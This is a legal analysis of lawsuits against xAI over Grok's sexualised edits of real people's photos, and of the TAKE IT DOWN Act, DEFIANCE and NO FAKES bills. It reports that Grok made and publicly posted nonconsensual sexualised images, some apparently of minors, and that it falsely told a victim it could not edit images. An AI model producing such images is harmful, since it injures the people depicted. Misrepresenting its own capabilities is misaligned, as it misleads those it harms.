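xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and advertised that it would answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject. In December 2024 the company connected the chatbot to the social network X, where users could send it requests by tagging @grok in a post. In August 2025 it released Grok Imagine, which had a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. On December 24, 2025, it let every X user ask Grok to edit pictures, according to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which opened the first California suit. Anyone could now ask for a sexualised version of a stranger's photograph, and Grok would post the result in public.

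The requests rose sharply after Musk asked Grok on December 31 for a picture of himself in a bikini, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for a group of minors. The two complaints cite different estimates of what followed. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men and children, and estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

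These figures are a poor guide to how many people could sue, because they are counts of pictures, not people, and don't show how many of the people depicted had objected. Berger Montague's lawyers write in one place that xAI harmed "thousands of women" and in another that the group they want to represent contains "hundreds of individuals".

On January 8 xAI limited Grok's image features on X to paying subscribers. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). On January 14 X announced that Grok would stop editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing in places where such edits are illegal, Newsday reported. xAI became part of Musk's SpaceX in February and now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

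### Doe v. xAI

A South Carolina woman, suing as Jane Doe, posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X on January 2. She alleges that the next morning she found a version in which Grok had put her in a revealing bikini, with nothing to mark it as fake. X at first refused to remove the picture, then took it down on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. When she complained to Grok, the chatbot generated a reply denying that it could edit images.

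Doe sued xAI in the Northern District of California on January 23, on behalf of everyone in the United States whom Grok had depicted in this way without consent. Two of her eleven claims, common-law appropriation and violation of section 3344, concern the use of her identity.

In both of them, Doe's lawyers allege that xAI knowingly used the women's likenesses "to advertise, sell, or solicit purchases of Grok", though they do not say that Doe's face appeared in a conventional advertisement. They argue that the two weeks in which all X users could edit pictures without paying worked as a "free trial". Once xAI started charging, Grok answered requests for sexualised pictures with a notice that only subscribers could edit images and a link to sign up. Subscriptions cost between $8 and $300 a month, and xAI had advertised spicy mode as a benefit of the more expensive ones.

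If true, these allegations are good evidence that xAI made money from the feature, but weaker evidence that it made money from Doe's likeness. Grok altered her photograph while the feature was still free, and the sign-up link appeared days later in replies to other people's requests. Section 3344 requires the use of her likeness to be connected directly enough with the advertising or selling.

Two earlier California cases help her on this point. In *Kellman v. Spokeo, Inc.* (2022), Judge Orrick refused to dismiss publicity claims against a website that advertised subscriptions with partly redacted profiles of real people. In *Young v. NeoCortext*, the watermark on each free face-swap promoted the paid version. Doe's picture had no watermark, but it appeared under Grok's own account, so anyone who saw it could learn what the tool would do. Her lawyers could call that a product demonstration.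 They could also argue that the picture was itself the product, like the T-shirts in *Comedy III*, although the picture was free.

Doe sued xAI, not the person who typed the request. Her lawyers treat xAI as the user of her likeness because its software made the picture and its account published it. Nobody at xAI chose to depict Doe, whereas in most of the older cases, including *Waits* and *Keller*, someone at the company had chosen to imitate the plaintiff.

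That difference matters most under section 3344, which covers only a person who "knowingly" uses a likeness. xAI could say that it didn't know about Doe's picture until she reported it. Doe could reply that the company knew what Grok was doing to women in general, and that her picture stayed up for days after her first report. A judge might decide that general knowledge is not enough. Her common-law appropriation claim is safer because the test quoted in *Ross v. Roberts* does not mention knowledge.

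The appropriation claim may also outlast the section 3344 claim because Doe lives in South Carolina. Her lawyers rely on California law because xAI has its headquarters in California and runs Grok from there. If the judge decides that California law does not cover people in other states, her lawyers can fall back on a group of South Carolina residents for the appropriation claim, but not for the section 3344 claim.

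Commercial advantage is also easier to show against the company. The stranger who asked for Doe's picture probably earned nothing from it, but xAI sells subscriptions. The publicity claim is therefore stronger against xAI than against the stranger, even though he chose the victim and many people would blame him first.

Doe's injury is mainly emotional rather than commercial. She describes shock, embarrassment and panic, and a fear that her employer would think she had posed for the picture. *Waits* supports damages for this kind of distress. Doe also lost about five hours of unpaid work. She mentions that nobody paid her for the use of her likeness, but she does not claim she could have sold it. Her lawyers accept that each person's damages are "relatively modest" compared with the cost of suing, which is why they want a class action.

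The publicity claims also have an advantage over laws written for sexual images. A bikini picture may not be explicit enough for some of those laws, but section 3344 applies to a person's likeness whatever she is wearing.

### The minors' class action

Three plaintiffs from Tennessee sued xAI in the same court on March 16. All were minors at the time of the alleged events. They allege that a person one of them knew turned ordinary photographs, including a yearbook picture, into sexual images and shared them on the messaging platform Discord. According to their original complaint, he used another company's app, which ran on Grok technology licensed from xAI.

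Their section 3344 claim alleges, in almost the same words as Doe's, that xAI "knowingly used" their likenesses to advertise or sell subscriptions to Grok. But their facts fit that wording less well than Doe's do, because Grok did not post the pictures in public, where they might have attracted customers, and a person using another company's app might not know that it used Grok. The plaintiffs allege that xAI profited from licence fees as well as subscriptions. They also cite a post in which Musk defended spicy mode by comparing it to the contest between the VHS and Betamax videotape formats, apparently alluding to the wider availability of pornography on VHS. The post suggests a commercial motive for allowing sexual content, but it does not show that xAI used these plaintiffs' likenesses to sell anything. They might do better to argue that the finished pictures were the product the customer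 received.

Their lawyers argue in more detail than Doe's that the company, rather than the customer, made the pictures. An image model typically starts with visual static and refines it step by step, and the customer controls none of those steps after typing the request. The lawyers call the result "the model's own creation", partly to get past Section 230. The argument accurately describes how the picture was made, but it does not establish that xAI knew whom the picture showed, and the original complaint has no common-law appropriation claim as an alternative.

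The plaintiffs say they suffer severe emotional distress and face a risk of stalking. Section 3344 requires a parent's or guardian's consent to the use of a minor's likeness, and the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that no parent could have consented to illegal images. But the publicity claim is a small part of the case. Under a federal statute for victims of child sexual abuse material, each plaintiff could recover $150,000 without proving a financial loss, 200 times section 3344's minimum of $750. She would have to prove that xAI knowingly produced, distributed or possessed the material, but not that it used her likeness in advertising.

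In July the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add two more plaintiffs and a new defendant, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The amended complaint states that the app used against the Tennessee plaintiffs relied on Stability AI's tools. That makes it harder to tell what part Grok played in their pictures. Grok's role is clearer in the claim of a new plaintiff from Wyoming, who alleges that her stepfather used it to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one childhood photograph.

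Stability AI would have a stronger defense than xAI against a claim that it knowingly used anyone's likeness, because people can download its models and run them on their own computers, where the company generally cannot see what users make. Stability AI told NPR that it has "implemented robust safeguards". Michigan Public's list of the amended claims includes product defects, negligence and nuisance but not the right of publicity, though the list may be incomplete.

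### St. Clair v. xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok altered photographs of her to show her naked and in other sexual contexts, and that xAI did not take the pictures down after she asked publicly and privately. Grok allegedly altered one photograph, taken when she was 14, to show her in a bikini. Another picture allegedly showed St. Clair, who is Jewish, in a bikini covered with swastikas.

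Her claims include defective design, negligence and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Unjust enrichment resembles the profit theory in the California suits, since under it a defendant can be made to give up a benefit that would be unfair to keep.

Sections 51 and 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law cover different parts of what St. Clair describes. Under section 51, she would have to show that xAI used her picture for advertising or trade. She could cite *Ali v. Playgirl*, where printing a drawing merely to attract attention counted as trade. She could also cite *Lehrman v. Lovo*, but Lovo offered its customers two particular voices, whereas xAI did not offer her face to anyone until a user asked for it. Unlike Doe under section 3344, she could recover ordinary damages without proving that xAI acted knowingly.

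Under Section 52-c, St. Clair would not have to show that her image was used for trade. The section fits the alleged nude pictures best. The bikini pictures might not be explicit enough, and xAI could argue that the section does not cover still images. xAI's knowledge would matter here as well, but St. Clair says she had told the company that she did not consent. If Grok made more pictures after that, xAI could hardly say that it had no reason to know.

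### xAI's answers and the rulings so far

xAI's reported court filings have dealt with where the suits should proceed and whether the plaintiffs may stay anonymous, rather than with the publicity claims. When journalists asked about Doe's suit, the company sent an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

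By the summer, Doe's suit had four plaintiffs, and xAI argued that the three who used X had to sue in Texas. X's terms of service have required this since November 2024. xAI said each of the three had clicked "Got it" on notices about updated terms and had kept using the site, as reported in KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of what the three saw when they signed up. One of them had joined in 2009, when the terms included nothing about future changes. The fourth plaintiff, whose father allegedly used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, was not said to use X.

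xAI also asked Judge Pitts to pause the suit while related criminal proceedings continued. He refused on September 28 either to pause the case or to transfer it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Three other judges in the same district had enforced X's Texas clause, so the plaintiffs could not have counted on winning.

The clause has caused more trouble for St. Clair, because xAI has sued her in Texas for breaking it. She answered that the terms do not apply because she is suing over pictures that others had Grok make of her, not over her own use of X (Fortune, 2026). In August xAI asked the Texas court to let its suit proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Her argument makes sense for a right that protects people against strangers, since Grok could have altered her photograph whether or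 not she had an account.

xAI might also argue that people who post photographs on X consent to what Grok does with them. The terms would then matter to the publicity claims themselves. The plaintiffs could answer with the rule from *Pavesich* that consent to one use is not consent to every use, and in New York xAI would need written consent.

In May xAI had asked Pitts to make the plaintiffs in Doe's suit use their real names, arguing that they had not shown a need for pseudonyms, according to Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026). He declined on July 30. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that he found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable. Pseudonyms matter for publicity claims because a plaintiff has to prove that the picture identifies her, and suing under her real name would draw new attention to it.

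### Why the plaintiffs add product liability and nuisance

Under product liability law, a company can be liable for harm its unsafe products cause. The plaintiff does not have to show that the company used her identity, gained from it or knew who she was, so these claims avoid the weakest points of the publicity claims. They may also help plaintiffs get past Section 230, because they concern how xAI built Grok rather than what it published.

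Doe's lawyers list four defects in Grok: it had no safeguard to ensure that people consented to sexualised pictures of themselves, it made such pictures, it posted them in public, and it could not delete its own posts when someone objected. They argue that safer designs were available because competitors already used them. Google and OpenAI removed sexual material from their training data, and AI companies commonly block suspicious requests and check finished pictures before showing them. By contrast, Grok generally had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" under its published instructions.

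xAI can dispute that comparison. NPR's report, published by Michigan Public, notes that Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis, though by July 2026 both companies' chatbots refused a simple request to do so. The minors' lawyers ask for more than Doe's. They argue that a model able to make sexual images of adults cannot reliably avoid making them of children, so the only safe design is one that makes no sexual images. A court that accepted this would be asking xAI to block lawful pictures too, which is the same objection that xAI makes to Minnesota's law.

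Doe also pleads, in the alternative, that Grok had a manufacturing defect, which normally means that a product departed from its intended design. On January 14 Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. If xAI relies on that statement to show that its design was safe, Doe's lawyers can argue that Grok departed from that design.

Both theories also have obstacles. Courts developed product liability mainly for physical goods that injure people or damage their property, while Doe complains of distress, lost time and harm to her reputation. xAI may also argue that Grok is a service rather than a product. Doe's lawyers left room for that argument when they called Grok "a product or service" in the appropriation claim.

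A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. Plaintiffs like the claim because a court that finds a nuisance can order xAI to end it for everyone, whereas an injunction under section 3344 would normally stop the company only from using the plaintiffs' likenesses. Annika Martin, who represents the minors, told NPR that the problem was "a scourge on society" and not only a harm to her clients. The claim is harder to make here because nuisance usually concerns something people hold in common, such as a road or a river, and each person's face is her own. Doe's lawyers answer that anyone who posts a photograph now runs the same risk.

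### The state suits and xAI's suit against a user

The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under consumer protection laws. Baltimore had brought a similar suit in March, relying on a local ordinance (City of Baltimore, 2026). These cases do not depend on whose face appeared in a picture. Virginia alleges that the companies made false or misleading statements about their safeguards. For example, in January X described changes meant to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes, but Virginia says users could still make such pictures through Grok's separate app and website.

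Oregon makes the same complaint and also alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that each wilful violation can bring a penalty of up to $25,000 in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia. Both states are also asking the courts to prohibit further violations and order the return of any gains.

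The state suits could help the private plaintiffs prove commercial advantage. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users, and that charging for image editing "simply made that generation profitable". Doe's lawyers would want any internal documents Virginia obtains that support this. But the state suits offer less to the people in the pictures. Penalties normally go to the state, and the restitution Virginia seeks is for consumers. In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, published by the Virginia Attorney General's Office, Jones described those consumers as X account holders whom the company had misled about the safety of their images. That description covers someone like Doe, but not a woman who never joined X and whose father altered her picture.

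X's safety team replied the day the suits were filed that X and Grok prohibit explicit images of real people made without their consent, and that users had deliberately got around the safeguards. xAI had already acted on that view in July, when it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

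Few people would dispute that a user can be responsible for such images, and a judgment against him would not clear xAI, since an advertising agency and its client were both liable for imitating Waits. The suit might still help xAI with the publicity claims, because suing a customer makes it easier for the company to deny that it knowingly used the victims' likenesses to attract customers. The plaintiffs would answer that xAI did not sue him until six months after it started charging for the feature.

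## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE and NO FAKES bills

The people suing xAI have had to rely on older laws partly because Congress has never passed a law written to let adults sue over sexual deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them, but it leaves enforcement to the government. The DEFIANCE bill would let the person depicted sue whoever made or shared the image. The NO FAKES bill would give everyone a federal right, much like the right of publicity, over digital replicas of their face and voice. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

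### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls a sexual deepfake a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine one. The Act takes its definition of "intimate" from a 2022 law, which covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so the bikini picture in Jane Doe's suit against xAI would probably not qualify.

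When the forgery depicts an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without that person's consent and either intended to cause harm or caused it. Psychological harm is enough. The crime does not cover matters of public concern, or anything the person depicted voluntarily exposed "in a public or commercial setting". The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the forgery depicts a minor, prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime.

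The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies whether or not the defendant made money, so it avoids the main weakness of a right of publicity claim. But a man who makes a deepfake and keeps it to himself does not commit this crime. A man who publishes a deepfake of an adult performer could argue that she had already exposed her body commercially, though prosecutors could reply that she never performed the scene he invented. The Act also has no provision on labels, so a defendant might argue that nobody could mistake a picture with "AI-generated" written across it for a genuine one.

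The duty to remove images took effect on May 19, 2026. It applies mainly to websites and apps that serve the public as forums for users' material, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt. An app that delivers a picture only to the user who asked for it is probably not covered either, because it is not a forum.

The person depicted, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the picture and states a good-faith belief that it was published without her consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. If it does not, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against it. The Act does not give her a claim against the platform.

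Prosecutors have used the Act against people who targeted many women. The first person convicted, James Strahler of Ohio, had sent harassing AI-generated material to at least six women, according to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to charges that also included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, according to ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted*. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Publishing a forgery of an adult carries at most two years, so the other crimes probably account for most of that sentence.

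By July, Court Watch had found three successful prosecutions, all of people who had abused several women, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Court Watch doubted that the Act would work as well against an ex-boyfriend or classmate who targets one person. The Act's wording covers those cases too, but federal prosecutors choose which cases to pursue and may not prioritize one involving a single picture.

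The government has also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 it seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of deepfake images and videos, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. The women depicted included heads of state and legislators. Prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A seizure doesn't remove copies from other sites, but none of the women had to sue or prove the value of her likeness.

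The FTC has moved more slowly against platforms. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, Newsroom America reported. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), asking people to report platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline. No FTC lawsuit under the Act appears in news coverage up to early December.

### Whether the removal duty threatens lawful pictures

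Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that the duty encourages platforms to remove lawful material. A platform that leaves a reported picture up risks a federal penalty, but it is not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no way to contest its removal and sets no penalty for false requests. An adult performer's ex-partner could therefore report pictures she had posted of herself, and a small platform might remove them without checking.

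The removal duty also covers more than the crime does. Prosecutors must show that a picture is not a matter of public concern, but the removal provisions contain no exception for pictures that are. A politician could ask a platform to remove a newsworthy picture even though publishing it was not a crime.

Supporters reply that victims need speed. Intimate images "can ruin lives and reputations", according to a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), published when the duty took effect. The Act also has some safeguards. A request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, and a platform has to comply only "reasonably". Platforms are protected from liability for mistaken removals only if the circumstances made it apparent that the picture was published unlawfully.

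The argument for speed is convincing, because a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but nobody can recall a sexual image that thousands of people have copied. But it does not explain why the Act provides no appeal after removal, since victims would lose little if the picture stayed down during the appeal.

### The DEFIANCE bill

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a judge must order a convicted offender to compensate the victim, but only a prosecutor can bring the case. The DEFIANCE bill would let the victim sue directly. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, ten days before Doe sued xAI.

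The U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would amend the 2022 law that the TAKE IT DOWN Act uses to define "intimate". The 2022 law lets people sue in federal court anyone who discloses an intimate image of them while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that they have not consented. They can recover $150,000 without proving any loss. But Congress wrote the law with real images in mind, and a man who put a woman's face on another person's naked body could argue that the intimate part of the picture does not show her. The bill would defeat this argument by expressly covering realistic pictures that misrepresent either the person or what makes the picture intimate.

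The 2022 law covers only disclosure. The bill would also let a woman sue someone who knowingly made or possessed a deepfake of her with the intent to disclose it, or who knowingly asked for one and received it. She would have to prove that he knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. A man who took her photograph from the internet without asking her could hardly claim he thought she had agreed.

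She could even sue a man who made a deepfake and never meant to show it to anyone, but she would also have to prove that he knew, or recklessly disregarded, that making it had harmed her or was reasonably likely to. This may be difficult if he kept the picture on his own computer and she found it by accident. The provision allowing such suits is the part of the bill most open to a First Amendment challenge, since the cases upholding intimate-image laws involved people who had shared the images.

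Under the rule about asking for a deepfake, a stranger who asked Grok for a nude picture of a woman could be liable even if a court decided that xAI, not the stranger, had produced it. Holding xAI liable would be harder because the woman would have to prove that the company knowingly produced the picture. The plaintiffs in the cases against xAI face a similar difficulty under section 3344.

The bill would keep the fixed sum of $150,000 but raise it to $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A plaintiff could instead recover her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. To establish his profits, she would need to prove only his gross revenue, and he would have to prove any deductions. The court could also award punitive damages, order him to delete the image, make him pay her legal fees and let her sue under a pseudonym.

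The fixed sum would help private people most. A nurse would not have to show what an advertiser would pay for her face, or put a dollar figure on her distress. But the same minimum would apply to a student who forwards one deepfake to a friend and to a man who publishes it to thousands of strangers. Many students could not pay $150,000, so a victim's lawyer might see no point in suing them.

Under the bill, a picture would count as a deepfake even if a caption or its setting made clear that it was not authentic. The bill's findings state that labels do not reduce the harm. The picture itself would have to look real, so a cartoon would not qualify.

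A woman would have ten years to sue, starting when she reasonably discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later. That is much longer than New York's section 52-c allows, and it would help people like the woman in *Friendfinder*, who found out late.

The bill has two gaps. First, it would leave Section 230 unchanged and provides that nothing in it limits or expands intellectual property law, so a woman could not use Section 230's intellectual property exception to sue a website over a user's upload. Second, it would extend the 2022 law's exceptions to deepfakes. One exception protects matters of public concern, and another covers commercial pornography, unless it was produced by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion of the person depicted. A website that sells deepfakes might claim the commercial pornography exception, although a court would have good reason to reject a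 reading that protected the businesses the bill targets.

The House had not voted on the bill by mid-November. Its own version, H.R. 3562, was introduced in May 2025 and sent to the House Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 3562 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still there. The full House normally votes only after a committee approves a bill or the leadership decides to bypass the committee. That explains the delay procedurally, but does not show whether House leaders object to the bill or have other priorities. If the House does not act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

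### What the NO FAKES bill would create

The NO FAKES bill covers digital replicas in general, from cloned singers to fake advertisements. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Chris Coons and their co-sponsors introduced the current version on May 20, 2026. It was the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18 (Donaldson 2026).

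The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the substitute text that Coons and Blackburn proposed, would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It defines a replica as a newly created, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as that individual. The definition includes still pictures, so a defendant could not use the argument about "audio visual" works available under New York's section 52-c.

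The right would be property, but its owner could not sell it outright during their lifetime. They could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's licence would need a court's approval, last no more than five years and end when the minor turned 18. Unions could negotiate different terms in collective agreements. These limits would largely solve the problem of the actress who has sold all her publicity rights.

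After the person's death, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing recent authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. Keeping an old recording on sale would be enough, so a singer's estate could renew easily. A nurse's family would probably lose the right after ten years, but until then they could sue over a sexual deepfake of her even if she had never earned anything from her likeness.

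The bill does not require a commercial use. Anyone who made an unauthorised replica available to the public could be liable if they actually knew it was one or deliberately avoided finding out. This is harder to prove than recklessness, which is enough under the DEFIANCE bill. As in that bill, a disclaimer would be no defence. An individual would owe $5,000 for each work, or the victim's losses plus any profits if that came to more. The court could add punitive damages for wilful violations.

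### Whether the exceptions cover sexual images

The bill exempts replicas in news, documentaries, biographies, commentary, satire and parody, with some conditions. None of these exceptions applies to a replica that depicts "sexually explicit conduct". So someone who posted a fabricated sex scene of a politician could not rely on the satire exception, but could still raise a First Amendment defense.

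The bill borrows its definition of that phrase from the federal law on child sexual abuse material. The definition covers real or simulated sex acts and "lascivious" displays of the genitals or pubic area, but not every nude picture. Someone who published a topless deepfake of a politician could therefore claim to be making satire. The bikini pictures from Grok would fall outside the definition too. If they count as digital replicas, though, the women shown in them would have a claim unless an exception applied. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE bill would probably not help those women.

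The bill would leave in place state laws written for sexually explicit replicas. It would override some other state claims over replicas in expressive works, but not those that existed on January 2, 2025.

### Platforms and AI companies under NO FAKES

The bill would count as intellectual property law under Section 230. Because it would also be federal law, Section 230 would not block a woman's claim against a platform even in California, where *Perfect 10* applies.

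Platforms could avoid liability by following a notice system. After receiving a valid notice, they would have to remove the replica as soon as technologically and practically feasible. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that matched the replica's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a file. A platform found liable despite a good-faith effort to follow the rules would owe at least $25,000 for each work. One that had made no such effort could owe up to $750,000 for each work, or more if the actual losses and profits were higher.

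The bill would give AI companies more protection. They would be liable for distributing a tool only if it was designed or marketed mainly to copy "a specifically identified individual", or had little other commercial use. An app that can undress anyone in a photograph is not designed around one identified person, so its maker could claim this protection even if the app had no lawful purpose. Minnesota's law, by contrast, was written to cover such apps. Grok's maker, xAI, could also claim the protection, but Grok posted pictures publicly on X as well. A plaintiff could argue that xAI had displayed the replicas itself rather than just supplying a tool, though she would still need to prove that xAI knew about them.

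### The dispute over free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation criticised the 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill for pushing platforms towards automated filters, threatening software that has lawful uses, and making it too easy to unmask anonymous speakers. The 2026 text still raises all three concerns. A filter can use digital fingerprints to detect that two files match, but not to tell whether a journalist posted the second one in a report about the first. The rule on tools is narrow enough to protect most general software. The concern about anonymity is more serious, because a court clerk would have to issue a subpoena for an uploader's identity if the paperwork was in order, without a judge first considering whether the claim had merit.

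The sponsors' main response is a new procedure for contesting removals. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents this procedure as a protection for free speech. Someone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000. *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (IPWatchdog, 2026) reports that Mitch Glazier of the Recording Industry Association of America also said the bill would secure freedom of expression.

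These changes make the bill more balanced than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has neither an appeal nor a penalty for false requests. But the appeal would be hard to use, and an anonymous satirist might reasonably give up on it. The uploader would have to sign it in front of a notary, give their contact details and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform could then restore the material after 14 days if nobody had sued, but it would not have to.

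Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, raised similar concerns when he blocked the NO FAKES bill on September 30. Blackburn had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee but now said it was not ready. He asked whether it might cover AI-generated videos that President Trump shares or satire from sites like *The Onion*, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn denied that the bill threatened free speech and described it as a tool against online scams. Coons said it had already been through hearings and committee review, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

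The exception for satire addresses part of Cruz's objection. But it covers only uses "consistent with the public interest" in "bona fide" satire, and a platform deciding whether to remove a joke would have to guess how a judge would read those words. The objection has little force for a realistic sex scene involving a private person, because such a scene is hard to describe as satire. Congress could protect that person by passing the DEFIANCE bill alone, without resolving the dispute over cloned voices and political jokes.

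### One image under all three

Suppose a man takes a nurse's photograph from her hospital's website and turns it into a realistic picture of her having sex. He posts it on a social network under a false name, to humiliate her, and charges nothing.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the man has committed a crime and could go to prison for up to two years. The nurse can ask the network to remove the picture, and it must do so within 48 hours. If it doesn't, she can report it to the FTC but cannot sue it under the Act. She would receive compensation from the man only if a prosecutor charged him and won.

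If the DEFIANCE bill were law, she could sue him for $150,000, and probably $250,000 because he was harassing her. She would first have to find out who he was, usually by asking a judge to order the network to identify him. She would still have no claim against the network for hosting his picture.

The NO FAKES bill would give her a quicker way to identify him, through the clerk's subpoena, but she might recover only $5,000 from him if she could not prove greater losses. The bill would be more useful against the network, which would have to remove the picture and block matching uploads. If the network ignored a valid notice, she might recover far more from it than from the man who made the picture.

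The result changes if he emails the picture to four colleagues instead of posting it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not define "publish", so he could argue that a private email is not publication. The Act also does not require email providers to remove anything. Under the NO FAKES bill, he could argue that he had not made the picture available to the public. The DEFIANCE bill would fit best because it covers any disclosure, however small the audience.

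As of early December 2026, the nurse has only the TAKE IT DOWN Act. For damages, she has to rely on state law. She would have a claim under a sexual deepfake law in California, and probably in New York. In a state without such a law, she may have to argue that he appropriated her likeness or violated her right of publicity.

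## Whether the right of publicity should be extended to sexual deepfakes

That argument's strength depends on who is suing and what the defendant did with the picture, as three hypothetical plaintiffs illustrate. Each sues in California and relies only on the right of publicity. California's common law is broader than most states', so a claim that fails there would probably fail in most of the country.

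### A singer, a student and a governor

A famous singer can sue a website operator who makes realistic sexual videos of her and sells them by subscription. She can prove every element of a common-law claim, because he used her face without her consent, made money from it and humiliated her. She can also sue under section 3344, because he knowingly used her likeness in something he sells, although the court in *De Havilland* doubted that a television drama was a "product" under that statute.

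The operator will answer that the First Amendment protects a video sold for profit as fully as any film. The transformative use test should favour the singer, since the videos copy her face exactly and sell because she is famous. The operator has a stronger argument under *Hoffman*, where the actor lost partly because the magazine had told its readers that it had altered his picture. If the website openly sells its videos as fakes, the operator can say that he deceived nobody either. The singer can reply that the California Supreme Court upheld the award over the Three Stooges T-shirts without asking whether they had misled any buyer.

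If she wins, she can recover the operator's profits, damages for her distress and perhaps punitive damages. A judge would probably forbid him to advertise with her name and face. She would find it harder to make him take the videos down under the right of publicity alone, because the judge in *Michaels* relied on copyright and privacy when he banned distribution of the tape. She also has to find the operator. If subscribers had made the videos and the website had only hosted them, a federal judge in California would probably follow *Perfect 10* and hold that Section 230 protects the website.

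The second plaintiff is an adult university student. Without her consent, a classmate uses an app to make a realistic sexual picture of her and sends it to his friends without charging them. They recognise her, and she stops going to lectures. Section 3344 does not help her, because the classmate neither sold nor advertised anything. Under the common law, she has to persuade a judge that his amusement or revenge was an advantage "commercially or otherwise". In New York, her publicity claim would fail because the state requires use for advertising or trade.

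The classmate has a weaker free speech defence than the website, since the picture concerns a private person and no public issue. But the student might gain little even if she won. She could collect damages for distress if he had any money, but the common-law claim does not provide section 3344's $750 minimum or legal fees. An injunction against him would not bind the friends who kept copies. The app's maker has more money and earns it from customers like him, but she would struggle to prove that it knew whose picture it was altering. California's separate deepfake statute would serve her much better, because it requires no advantage to the defendant and offers fixed damages.

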